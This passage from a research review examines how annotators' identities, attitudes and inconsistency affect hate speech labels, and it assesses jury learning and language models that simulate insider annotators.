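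Severity is a confusing name, because annotators with high severity set a higher bar for calling something hateful and so report less hate. Suppose an annotator is choosing between the two answers and the other three terms add up to 0.5. With a severity of 0, the annotator's odds of picking the more hateful answer are e^0.5, or about 1.65, a probability of 62%. With a severity of 1, the probability is 38%.

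Kennedy and colleagues put each group of comments in four batches, and every annotator also rated six comments from a common reference set of 70. This overlap allows the model to compare annotators who never labelled the same comment outside the reference set.

Under the model, a strict annotator and a lenient one should give different answers to the same comment, so Kennedy and colleagues look for annotators who are consistent with themselves rather than with each other. But if the members of some group are more sensitive to every kind of comment, the model attributes this to their individual severities and adjusts the comments' scores accordingly. The model cannot show whether the sensitive annotators were right.

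### Whether severity depends on the target

In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (2022), Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues asked whether annotators rate comments more or less severely when the comments are about their own group. They call this identity sensitivity and avoid the word "bias" because it would imply that somebody knows the correct label. They tested for it in three ways, focusing on race.

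They first fitted the model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people. For each of the 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds, they subtracted the severity for comments about Black people from the severity for comments about white people. A positive result, or lean, means the annotator reports hate more readily in comments about Black people.

The median lean was 0.35 for Black annotators and −0.03 for white annotators. The typical Black annotator's odds of choosing the more hateful of two answers were therefore 1.42 times as high (e^0.35) for a comment about Black people as for an equally hateful one about white people. If the probability was 50% for the comment about white people, it would be about 59% for the one about Black people. The typical white annotator's odds were nearly the same for both comments, with a ratio of 0.97.

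Individual annotators' leans varied greatly in both groups, but much of that variation is probably noise. The data included only 7,333 sets of labels on comments about white people, an average of fewer than two for each of these annotators.

For the second test, the researchers kept one severity per annotator and added a term for how it shifted with each target. Most annotators showed no detectable shift. Among those who showed one at a threshold of p < 0.1, white annotators were considerably less sensitive than Black annotators to comments about Black people, and the reverse held for comments about white people. That threshold is loose enough that about 430 of the 4,276 annotators would pass it for each target even if nobody's severity shifted. The results of the first two tests correlated at 0.77, but this only checks the method, because both used the same answers.

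The third test covered eight racial groups and 55,603 sets of labels. It added a term for every pairing of annotator race and target race:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ + μ

A positive μ means that annotators of one race report hate more readily when the target is of a given race. For most groups, μ was positive when annotator and target were of the same race. The result was clear for white annotators (p = 0.0001) and Black annotators (p = 0.0007), and weaker for Asian and Middle Eastern annotators (both about p = 0.02). The latter two results would not be significant after a strict correction for testing eight groups. Latino annotators showed no significant effect, even though they supplied many labels.

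White annotators were also more sensitive to comments about their own race. Knowledge gained from belonging to a marginalised group does not easily explain this. A simpler explanation is that people react more strongly when someone attacks a group they belong to, which could also account for some of Black annotators' sensitivity. Sachdeva and colleagues welcome greater sensitivity when it protects marginalised groups and reject it when it reinforces white supremacy. That is a moral distinction, and the model measures sensitivity the same way in both cases.

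They also compared ratings of individual reference comments, which had far more annotators than usual. One comment was that women don't need to be funny because they can have sex anyway. Women found it significantly more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both sexes generally agreed that it was not hate speech. A study that collected only yes-or-no hate speech labels would have missed this difference. This supports Cercas Curry and colleagues' proposal to ask about hate and offence separately.

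### Bias intensity and prevalence

Giorgi and colleagues used the same collection but compared labels directly, without an item response model. They paired each insider's answer to the hate speech question with each outsider's answer about the same comment. The possible answers, in order, were "not hate", "maybe" and "hate". A pair was an over-report if the insider's answer was closer to "hate", and an under-report if the outsider's was. The terms don't imply that either person was wrong.

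Two measures summarise the pairs:

intensity = (over-reports − under-reports) / (over-reports + under-reports)

prevalence = (over-reports + under-reports) / all pairs

Intensity measures how one-sided the disagreements are, and prevalence measures how common they are. If 100 pairs contain 30 over-reports, 10 under-reports and 60 agreements, intensity is (30 − 10) / 40 = 0.5 and prevalence is 40 / 100 = 0.4. With three over-reports, one under-report and 96 agreements, intensity is still 0.5, but prevalence is only 0.04. Multiplying the two gives the net difference, which is 20 extra reports per 100 pairs in the first case and two in the second.

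Giorgi and colleagues compared insiders and outsiders for 29 attributes, such as belonging to a particular religion or age group. The labels differed significantly for 16 of them, with insiders reporting more hate in ten cases and less in six. The researchers conclude that insiders have a mild tendency to report more hate, but the count alone is weak evidence for this. If each direction were equally likely, insiders would report more hate in at least ten of 16 cases about 23% of the time.

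Most of the differences were also modest, with intensities between −0.25 and 0.25. At 0.25, insiders gave the more hateful answer in about 63% of disagreements. The differences were much larger for a few groups. Transgender annotators' labels on comments about transgender people often differed from other annotators' labels, mostly in one direction. Differences were also large for older people and Mormons, but the collection has only 60 Mormon annotators.

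The researchers then compared each annotator group's labels with everyone else's, on comments about each target group. The labels differed significantly in 900 of the 1,950 combinations (46%). The rate was not much higher, at 55%, when the annotators belonged to the target group. The two rates are only roughly comparable because the groups differ in size, but they suggest that belonging to the target group is one of many characteristics associated with different labels.

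One of the clearest patterns was that older annotators generally reported more hate than younger ones, whoever the target was. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that younger people may be desensitised because they see more toxic language on social media. Atheists and people with doctorates tended to report less hate. Men reported more hate against gay people than other annotators did, with an intensity of 0.74, although most men in the collection are straight.

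Pairing every insider with every outsider gives some comments far more influence than others. A reference comment with 20 insiders and 200 outsiders produces 4,000 pairs, while an ordinary comment with one insider and two outsiders produces two. The findings may therefore depend heavily on how annotators reacted to the 70 reference comments.

### Language models on the same comments

Giorgi and colleagues repeated the exercise with four small open language models in place of the human annotators: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct and Starling-LM-7B-alpha. Their main results come from SOLAR, whose labels changed most when it was given a persona. For each of the 136,000 human labels, they gave SOLAR the annotator's demographic details and asked it to label the comment as that person would.

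Only 65 of the 1,950 combinations showed a significant difference, compared with 900 for people. Both people and the model showed one in 36 combinations, but the intensities were essentially unrelated (r = −0.1). When SOLAR played Christians, for instance, it consistently reported less hate against bisexual people than in other roles. These models are small and old by current standards, and the result may reflect how weakly they respond to a list of demographic details more than what language models can do in general.

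Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the Rasch model to nine much larger language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without giving them personas. All nine reported hate more readily than the median human annotator. Their severity also shifted significantly with the target in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group. All nine reported hate in comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and they generally reported it less readily in comments about gay people.

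These models' thresholds vary with the target even though none of the models belongs to a target group, so such variation is not in itself a sign of lived experience. A shift in threshold also doesn't show that a model is wrong. Sachdeva and Boudol compared the models' scores with those of human annotators, few of whom were Muslim, so the models may have reported too much hate against Muslims, or the annotators may have reported too little.

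### Which wording prompts the labels

If insiders recognise things that outsiders miss, the two groups should respond to different words. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, tested this on 44,813 annotation records for comments about people of colour. They represented each comment's meaning as a list of numbers, used those numbers to predict how hateful annotators rated it, and checked whether the relationship differed between white annotators and annotators of colour.

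They found a statistically significant but small difference, which explained 1.9% of the variation left after they accounted for the comment's wording and the annotator's race. White annotators seemed to respond more to openly violent words and comparisons with disease, and annotators of colour to material that depends on context, such as arguments in Spanish within Latino communities. This is roughly what the argument from knowledge predicts.

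When the researchers switched to another set of word representations, the overall difference was about the same size, but most of these themes changed. White annotators now seemed to respond more to academic and medical vocabulary. Only the Spanish-language theme appeared both times.

The researchers also caution that dividing annotators into "white" and "people of colour" is a coarse proxy for their social position and does not show whether an annotator belongs to the group a comment targets. The comparison of white and non-white annotators by Larimore and others has the same weakness.

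A more basic problem is that the study predicted the collection's hate speech score, which cannot differ between two annotators of the same comment. One of the curators explains in Hugging Face's *hatespeech 3-class column* discussion that the score is a single value per comment, combining the answers of everyone who rated it. If a white annotator and a Black annotator gave opposite answers about a comment, both records would carry the same score. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from which comments each group rated. The analysis also treated the records as independent even though some comments recur many times, so a slight imbalance in those comments could look highly significant. A proper test would need to predict each annotator's own answers.

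### Selection, sparse labels and many comparisons

Kennedy and colleagues randomly allocated groups of comments to batches, so insiders and outsiders should have received similar material. But the annotators were Mechanical Turk workers who accepted a task that took about 49 minutes and paid $7, not a random sample of their groups. Black workers who choose to spend that time reading hostile comments may differ from other Black Americans, and white workers who do so may differ from other white Americans in other ways.

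The annotators also decided which comments were about a group, and they did not always agree. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67 for whether a comment targeted people by race and 0.34 for whether it targeted them by age. If only outsiders read a comment containing a coded insult that only insiders would recognise as being about them, nobody marks the target, and the comment drops out of the comparison. These analyses may therefore exclude the comments on which insiders' knowledge would matter most.

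The collection averages about 3.5 annotators per comment, but the reference comments raise this figure. If each annotator rated six reference comments, those ratings would make up roughly 50,000 of the 136,000 sets of labels, leaving about two for each ordinary comment. Both annotators of an ordinary comment will usually be outsiders. Statistical models can pool thousands of such comments to estimate an average difference, but they cannot show which comments insiders understand better.

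Testing many combinations also risks false positives. With 1,950 tests and a threshold of p < 0.1, about 195 would come out significant by chance. Giorgi and colleagues used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.1 / 1,950, the next smallest with 0.1 / 1,949, and so on. This keeps the chance of any false positive to 10% or less if the individual p-values are sound, but they would be too small if the tests treated overlapping pairs of labels as independent. The correction also makes real differences harder to detect in small groups, so the lack of a significant difference for Muslim or Hindu annotators is not evidence that they label as everyone else does.

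The collection contains no independent record of which labels are correct. Giorgi and colleagues acknowledge that insiders who report more hate may have noticed something other annotators missed.

### Identity or beliefs

Researchers cannot assign race at random, so a difference between racial groups may come from something else that differs between them, such as political beliefs. In the analysis by Sachdeva and colleagues, liberals leaned more than conservatives towards reporting hate in comments about Black people. The difference was larger for race, but the evidence for a difference was much stronger for politics (p = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵) than for race (p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴), partly because the collection has many more liberals and conservatives than Black annotators.

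The researchers checked whether Black annotators were more likely to be liberal, non-religious, female or queer, and found only weak correlations, all below 0.1. This makes it less likely that those traits explain the whole racial difference. However, correlations with membership of a small group tend to be low even when that group differs noticeably from everyone else. For example, if 9% of annotators were Black, and 55% of them were liberal, compared with 40% of the others, the correlation would be about 0.09.

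In two online studies for *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked politically and demographically diverse annotators about their attitudes, including political leaning, racist beliefs and views on free speech. Conservatives and people who scored high on racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, but more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Prejudice could therefore produce errors in both directions, so such errors alone do not show that outsiders lack knowledge.

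Stereotypes are a related explanation. The published version of *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) examined how novice annotators' views of a group related to their labels. It used a Rasch model to score how readily each annotator reported hate in posts mentioning each of eight social groups. Annotators who saw a group as competent were more sensitive to hate against it. Two outsiders can therefore have quite different thresholds because one sees the group as more competent.

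Age and personality may also matter. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), by Sang and Stanton, reports that older and younger people used the same rating questions differently, as did people with different personalities. For example, extraversion and agreeableness affected how people rated content for groundless accusations and for fear of a group. The researchers note that these patterns do not directly show how people's beliefs about hate speech differ.

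Differences in attitude could produce the whole difference between insiders and outsiders. Suppose that, in both groups, people who consider prejudice a serious problem flag 40 posts in 100 and everyone else flags 20. If 80% of insiders and 50% of outsiders consider it serious, insiders will flag an average of 36 posts and outsiders 30. A project that wanted more posts flagged could then recruit outsiders who consider prejudice serious, and they would flag 40.

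Lived experience could still matter, since people may consider prejudice serious because they have experienced it. If so, experience affects labels partly through attitudes, and an analysis that adjusts for attitudes will remove some of the effect it is meant to measure. A project that recruits annotators for their views on racism has also largely chosen its labels in advance, and the people running it must be able to explain why those views are the right ones.

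### From group averages to individuals

Even a reliable difference between groups is a weak guide to how any two people will differ. Suppose an insider has a 59% chance of flagging a borderline post and an outsider has a 50% chance, a gap about the size of the shift for Black annotators above. If they judge the post independently, they will agree half the time. Only the insider will flag it 29.5% of the time, and only the outsider 20.5%. The outsider will therefore be the one who flags the post in about two out of five disagreements.

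In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) added annotators' demographic information to models that predict how individual people will label toxic content, but the predictions did not significantly improve. Average differences between groups were of little use once the models could learn from each person's own labels.

A project can measure an annotator's strictness more directly. Kennedy and colleagues estimated each annotator's severity from at most 26 comments, and report a reliability of 94% for the differences between annotators. A short trial on a common set of posts can therefore show a good deal about someone's general threshold, which a demographic form cannot. To test whether the annotator also recognises insults that other people miss, the project would have to include some in the trial.

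## Disagreement among members of the same target group

Studies have found a lot of disagreement among members of the targeted group about how to label posts containing reclaimed slurs. Many members have heard or used these words among friends, which should give them a clear advantage in judging the posts, but this knowledge doesn't seem to settle the label. Some of the disagreement may have little to do with how well annotators understand the words.

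### Three slurs and 21 annotators

For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues recruited Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to label texts containing the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) or the b-word. Each annotator chose one word that a community they belonged to had reclaimed. The researchers selected 100 texts for each word from about 12,000 X posts and examples in existing hate speech collections.

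The annotators said whether the word expressed pride in the group, camaraderie within it, or neither. They also said whether the use was derogatory, whom it was aimed at, and what the context was, such as a quotation or sarcasm. They then said whether they would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. The task was descriptive, meaning that the researchers defined the categories but gave no rule for what to report. They told annotators to answer from their own lived experience, not as representatives of their communities.

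The paper gives conflicting numbers of annotators. One passage gives nine for the f-word and six for the b-word, while others give the reverse. The label totals, 900 sets of answers for the b-word and 600 each for the f-word and n-word, show that nine people labelled the b-word and six labelled each of the other two.

Agreement was low on every question. Chance and colleagues report an overall alpha of 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word, each roughly the average over the seven questions. Annotators agreed most on whether a use was derogatory (0.19 to 0.33) and much less on the kind of reclamation (0.05 to 0.18). On whether to report a text, alpha was 0.17 to 0.20 if the text's author belonged to the group and −0.06 to 0.25 if not.

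The published alphas and answer totals also show roughly how often two annotators would agree about reporting a text:

| Word | Would report: author in the group | Would report: author outside it | Two annotators agree: author in the group | Two annotators agree: author outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 29% | 56% | 66% | 63% |
| b-word | 41% | 56% | 61% | 63% |
| n-word | 24% | 54% | 70% | 47% |

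When an author who isn't Black used the n-word, the annotators agreed slightly less often than if they had tossed coins. That could happen if they applied different blanket rules. Suppose three annotators reported every use by such an author and the other three reported none. Only six of the 15 possible pairs would agree, or 40%, and alpha would be about −0.2, even if all six annotators understood every text perfectly. The published totals don't show whether the annotators divided this way.

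### What went with reporting a text

The researchers used XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees, to find which features helped predict the decision to report. They counted how often the trees used each feature. The trees used the author's assumed group membership most often. Other prominent features were whether the annotator considered the use derogatory and whether the author had aimed the slur at themselves. These counts show that a feature helped predict the answers, but not whether it made reporting more or less likely.

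Chance and colleagues write that assumed membership mattered more for the f-word and b-word than for the n-word, but reporting rates changed most for the n-word, from 24% to 54%.

In a second analysis, annotators were more likely to give different answers for the two kinds of author when they saw the use of the slur as an expression of pride. Compared with texts they considered not reclaimed, the increase was 42 percentage points for the f-word, 17 for the b-word and 12 for the n-word. The effects of other features varied by word. When a text discussed the slur itself rather than the group's identity, annotators were 23 points more likely to change their answer for the n-word but 15 points less likely for the f-word. The paper's text describes these results as not statistically significant, but its table marks many of them as significant. With six to nine annotators per word, the figures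 are best read as a description of these annotators only.

### Upbringing and personal history

Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest some reasons for the disagreement. Both people interviewed about the b-word had grown up hearing it used against women and came across its reclaimed use later, through college, social media and new communities. One said that people in several countries outside the United States use it more openly to keep women in their place. The two people interviewed about the n-word said their boundaries had shifted as they changed communities and learned more of its history. One had grown up in Nigeria, where other slurs were more common.

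All three people interviewed about the f-word knew similar slurs in their native languages. One of them, who is trans, did not reclaim the word and saw it as belonging mainly to gay men who are not trans. This person still counts as an insider in the study because the target group is LGBTQIA+ people.

Some disagreements came from gaps in knowledge that being a woman doesn't fill. Two annotators gave opposite answers about the context of a tweet that mocked women for wanting "a lemonade moment". One took the phrase as a reference to Beyoncé's album *Lemonade*, and the other thought it was nonsense.

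Annotators' views of moderation may also have affected their answers, because the last two questions asked what they wanted an automatic system to do. One interviewee distrusted such systems after losing a Facebook Marketplace account, apparently for having the word "trans" in their profile. Someone in that position could think a text is hateful but not want one of these systems to report it.

The sample was too small and unusual to show what any of these communities thinks, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that it does. They recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, all networks for people in AI research, and gave no training because they expected members to understand the importance of careful labelling. Of the 54 people who completed the screening survey, 21 finished the task. The study is still good evidence that insiders can disagree a great deal, even when they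 have similar professional backgrounds. But no outsiders labelled the same texts, so it can't show whether insiders disagree more or less than outsiders do.

### Slurs labelled by gender-queer annotators

An earlier study, *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024), used a written definition and found more agreement. The researchers started with tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They picked tweets that used slurs in ways that seemed harmless but that an automatic classifier had scored as highly toxic. They replaced each slur with a blank to make 109 templates, then filled these with eight different LGBTQ+ slurs. Six gender-queer annotators labelled the results, two per text. The researchers use "gender-queer" to include transgender and non-binary people, among others.

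The definition of harm had 11 criteria. Nine, such as using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority, applied only if the author was outside the group. The other two, causing reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system, applied to anyone. Annotators marked each text as harmful, not harmful or uncertain, once for an author in the group and once for an author outside it.

The two annotators considered 15.5% of texts harmful if the author belonged to the group and 82.4% if not. Much of this gap follows from the definition of harm, which exempts group members from most of the criteria. The annotators gave the same answer for 83% of texts by authors in the group and 69.5% of texts by authors outside it. Dorn and colleagues report kappas of 0.80 and 0.60 respectively, but these look too high. With three possible answers, chance agreement would normally be at least a third,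 so an ordinary kappa could not exceed about 0.75 for the first set and 0.54 for the second.

The annotators agreed more often than those in the study of three slurs, even though they had an extra answer to choose from. The written definition probably helped, as detailed guidelines did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. But the researchers had also chosen texts that looked harmless, and the same sentences recurred with different slurs, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

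The studies also suggest that communities differ in what they accept from outsiders. The gender-queer annotators were less likely to find harm when an author outside the group quoted a slur or objected to one. In the study by Chance and colleagues, quotations of the n-word were among the texts for which the author's identity mattered most, which suggests that several annotators would accept them only from a Black author.

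Belonging to a broad group doesn't make someone a target of every slur against it. Four of the six gender-queer annotators described their relationship to the slurs. All four identified with "queer", two with the f-word, and only one with a slur for trans people.

Dorn and colleagues removed 88 texts that one annotator had called harmful and the other harmless. They then used the remaining labels to test five automatic systems, including Perspective API and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Among texts written by members of the group, the annotators had labeled as harmful at most 40% of those that each system flagged. This is strong evidence that the systems overreacted to slurs, but removing the most disputed texts makes the labels look more settled than they were.

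### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Two members of the same target group can label a post differently without having any lasting difference of opinion, because the same person can also label a post differently at different times. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 native German speakers fluent in English label 96 posts as hateful or not hateful, then label them again two to eight weeks later. Half of the posts appeared in the other language the second time, but this did not make the annotators less consistent.

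On average, annotators repeated their own label for 74.5% of posts (kappa 0.49) and matched another annotator's for 64.2% (kappa 0.28). One person repeated only 20% of their labels, which is much worse than guessing and suggests a mix-up rather than a change of mind. Without that person, the average for repeated labels would be about 77%.

Different annotators disagreed with each other on about 36% of posts, and the same annotator gave a different answer the second time on about 26%. If everyone had the same chance of flagging a given post, these figures would be equal, so the difference of about ten percentage points roughly measures how much disagreement came from lasting differences between people. However, the annotators were not recruited from the targeted groups, and members of those groups may have firmer views about slurs against them. Chance and colleagues did not repeat any texts,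 so nobody knows how much of the disagreement they found would have remained if the same people had labeled the texts again.

Self-consistency was similar in *Consistency is Key* (2023), by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues. Sixteen crowd workers labelled posts that earlier annotators had disagreed about for offensive language. When they labelled the same posts again two weeks later, they repeated 74.4% of their labels. The researchers suggest that if annotators disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, they probably have different views, and that if they also contradict themselves, the post is probably ambiguous or difficult.

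The researchers' own test did not support this, though it is plausible. They had two experts sort the posts into straightforward, subjective and ambiguous, and found no significant relationship between these categories and the annotators' consistency. The experts' agreement on the categories was also low, with a kappa of 0.26 for the offensive language posts.

### One or two insiders as a gold standard

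Low agreement is a serious problem for a project that uses one or two insiders to supply gold labels. A different pair might have given different ones. If alpha is treated as the correlation between two annotators' answers, a standard formula estimates how closely the average answers of two separate panels would match:

correlation between panels = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

Agreement on whether to report f-word texts by authors in the group had an alpha of 0.17. At that level, two panels of two people each would correlate at only 0.29, and each panel would need about 20 people to reach 0.80. Larger panels also smooth out individual people's inconsistency. In the experiment by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, the majority label of all 22 annotators stayed the same for 88.4% of posts.

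Larger panels would not help with texts in which a non-Black author uses the n-word. Alpha for these texts was below zero, so the annotators showed no sign of agreeing on which were worse. A project would first have to decide which annotators' rule to follow.

Insiders may still know more than outsiders, despite these disagreements. For all three words, annotators agreed more about whether a use was derogatory than about whether to report it, so some of them may have understood a text in the same way but wanted different things done about it.

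Missing context can also lower agreement. Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of context*, had ten trained students label more than 10,000 YouTube comments in two rounds, one with the full discussion thread and one without it. Two students labelled each comment in each round, and no student labelled the same comment in both. The median alpha was 0.617 with the thread and 0.582 without it. For replies, which depend more on what came before, it was 0.600 with the thread and 0.548 without it.

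Those gains are small, so a missing thread alone is unlikely to explain alphas near 0.2. Context can still change the labels. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), crowd workers labelled 18% of about 8,000 tweets as abusive when they saw each tweet alone, but 10% when they also saw the preceding tweets. The annotators of reclaimed slurs knew which group to assume the author belonged to, but not whom the author was addressing or in what tone. One interviewee said of some b-word texts that "this could be nothing or hate speech".

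### How many insiders a survey needs

A project that wants to know what share of a group considers a post hateful needs far more people than any of these studies had. The textbook formula, given in *Survey Sample Size and Weighting*, is n = (sZ / E)². Here n is the number of people, E is the margin of error, and Z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence level. The standard deviation, s, is 0.5 when opinion is evenly split, which is the hardest case. This gives:

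n = 1.96² × 0.25 / E²

Estimating the share of a target group that considers a post hateful to within 10 percentage points requires 97 insiders. A margin of five points requires 385, and a margin of three requires 1,068. By the same formula, a panel of nine has a margin of about 33 points and a panel of six about 40. The formula is only approximate for such small panels, but an exact calculation also gives a wide range. If three out of six insiders call a post hateful, the share in the whole group could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%.

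These numbers apply to each group separately, so a project that wants to report the views of gay men and of trans people, each with a margin of ten percentage points, needs 97 gay men and 97 trans people. Having the same few people label more posts doesn't make up for a small sample. If three annotators would report every outsider's use of a slur and three would report none, having them label a thousand more posts won't show how common either view is in the community.

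The calculation also assumes a random sample. According to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023), the margin applies only when everyone in the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Volunteers from a crowdwork site or a professional network don't meet this condition. Dutwin (2025) adds in *It's Time to Be Honest* that volunteer samples are often close to the right answer for a whole country but are less dependable for particular demographic groups. A project that recruits 97 volunteers should therefore expect its real error to be larger than ten points.

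Hiring 97 insiders per group is affordable for a small set of posts. Chance and colleagues paid annotators $45 each to answer seven questions about each of 100 texts, so 97 insiders would cost about $4,400 per group at that rate. Having 97 insiders label every post in a training set of 50,000 would cost about $2.2 million.

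## Whether models can stand in for insider annotators

Few projects can afford to have enough insiders label every post, so researchers have looked for ways to predict what insiders would say. One way is to train a model on insiders' labels. In the simplest version, Suvarna and colleagues trained a classifier on those labels alone, but such a classifier gives a single answer for the whole group. Other researchers keep each annotator's labels separate so that a model can predict how particular people would respond. The alternative to training on insiders' labels is to instruct a general-purpose language model to answer as, say, a Muslim woman.

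### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the person running a classifier choose whose judgement it imitates. Five people had rated each of the 107,620 comments in their data from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and each of the 17,280 annotators had rated at least 20. The system works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict the rating that each annotator would give to a new comment. It uses the comment's wording, the groups the annotator belongs to, and a set of numbers that it learns for that annotator alone. Film websites predict their users' ratings in a similar way.
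2. The person running the system describes a jury of 12, for example six women and six people of any gender.
3. The system fills the seats with random annotators who fit the description, predicts each one's rating, and averages the 12 ratings.
4. It repeats the draw many times (100 in the researchers' tests) and takes the median of the juries' averages as the verdict. It also shows how many of the juries would have decided differently.

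A developer can vary the jury by post, for example by reserving six seats for Black jurors whenever a tweet contains a hashtag about Black Lives Matter. This would give insiders more say over posts that concern them.

On 5,000 new comments, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.61 points. An ordinary classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone, was off by 0.90. A version that used the annotators' groups but did not distinguish between individuals was off by 0.81, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The full model reduced the error especially for Black annotators' ratings, from 1.12 to 0.65.

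Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 moderators whose juries they analysed chose non-white jurors at 2.9 times their share in the original data, and the juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on about 14% of comments. The researchers didn't compare these juries with one that matched the original annotators, so some of the differences may have come from the change of model.

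Jury learning still depends on insiders. A jury can include only people who have already rated comments, and the software doesn't allow jurors from a group with too few members in the data. The method also does little to address the argument from standing. A woman who once rated 20 comments could sit on thousands of simulated juries without knowing it, and she would have no chance to argue with the other jurors or change her mind.

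### Predicting the target group's ratings

With jury learning, somebody has to decide which group a post targets before choosing a suitable jury. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, automated that decision using the same collection of ratings and two models. The first lists the groups a text may harm. The second predicts a person's rating from the text, their demographics and their answers to a short survey, such as whether they consider toxic comments a problem. The system then predicts the ratings of annotators who belong to the groups the first model listed.

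The system's error in predicting the average rating from members of the target group was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model that saw only the text. On comments that members found at least somewhat offensive, the error fell from 0.96 to 0.80.

The first model is a weak point. When Fleisig and colleagues checked 100 comments by hand, it had identified exactly the right groups for 58% of them and got the list at least partly right for 81%. Coded insults are likely to cause trouble, because if the model fails to identify the target, the wrong people's views will be used, or nobody's.

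The "group" rating that the system predicted also often came from a single person. About 16% of the annotators in Gordon and colleagues' test data were Black. With five annotators per comment, about two-thirds of the comments that had any Black annotator would have had exactly one. A small error on those comments means that the system predicted one person's rating well, but establishing what Black people in general think is much harder.

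### Past labels and demographic profiles

These two studies differ on which information about an annotator improves a model's predictions. Gordon and colleagues improved their predictions greatly by letting the model distinguish individual annotators. Fleisig and colleagues found that adding an identification number made theirs slightly worse, while adding demographics and survey answers reduced the error from 0.88 to 0.69. They suspect their model used descriptions in words better than arbitrary numbers.

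Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this more directly. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on five datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The ratings covered offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations, but not hate speech as such. They gave some versions of the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education, some an identification number, some both, and some neither.

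When the model had already seen other ratings by the same annotators, demographics improved its predictions a little and annotator ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers brought no further gain. Neither noticeably improved predictions for people the model had never seen. ID numbers could not have helped there, but demographics should have if the model had learned how groups differ.

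This seems to be because a detailed profile can identify an individual annotator. If only one annotator is a Black woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, the model can learn her labeling habits from her profile without learning anything about Black women. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics helped mostly with annotators who had unique profiles, and brought no consistent gain for those with common profiles.

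This may also account for some of the improvement Fleisig and colleagues reported. They split their data by comment, so the same people rated comments in both the training and test sets, and fewer than 9% of the distinct profiles belonged to more than one annotator. Someone would have to test their system on new annotators to find out whether it had learned about groups.

Models trained this way can also make annotators look more alike than they are. Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues (2025), in *Not Just Who or What*, trained small models to predict how each of 48 people had judged whether a word was hateful in its context. Agreement among the people had an alpha of 0.45. Judging by the published scores, agreement among the simulated annotators had an alpha of about 0.72 in the most varied version and 0.81 in the most accurate one. Information about who the annotator was barely improved the most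 accurate version, which predicted 70.4% of labels correctly with that information and 70.0% without it.

Simulated panels can hide disagreement, partly because a model usually predicts each person's most likely answer. Suppose each of 100 insiders has a 60% chance of calling a post hateful. The most likely answer for each is "hateful", so the simulated panel is unanimous, even though about 40 of the real insiders would disagree. A developer can avoid this by reporting the probabilities instead, if they are accurate.

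### Trying to recover minority views after labelling

A developer who already has a collection may hope to recover minority views by changing how the model learns from it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested this on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they were divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

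The researchers trained three copies of BERT, an older language model. They call all three interventions, but the first used majority votes, so only the other two were corrections. The second learned what proportion of annotators chose each label. The third learned the labels of 106 annotators separately, as in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), and then averaged its predictions for them.

| Training labels | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Disputed posts where the model matched a minority label | Average confidence in errors between "hate speech" and "offensive" |
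|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 29.1% | 0.710 |
| Proportions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 30.8% | 0.648 |
| Separate annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 30.7% | 0.495 |

Neither correction improved accuracy on disputed posts. The main benefit was that the third model was less confident when it was wrong, which could help a platform decide which posts a person should review.

However, accuracy is a poor test of whether a model has recovered minority views, because it measures agreement with the majority. It is also bound to drop somewhat on disputed posts, since three other annotators might have voted differently. The share of posts on which a model matched a minority label is more informative, and it hardly changed. But the third model averaged its predictions for all 106 annotators, which lets the majority outvote the minority again. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this. They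 did not try jury learning because HateXplain has no demographic information for choosing jurors.

They want to fix the problem at the labelling stage because a majority label presents a contested judgement as fact, and a model trained on it learns the same false certainty. They recommend a graded scale of harm and annotators from the communities under discussion, who should take part voluntarily and receive fair pay and mental health support.

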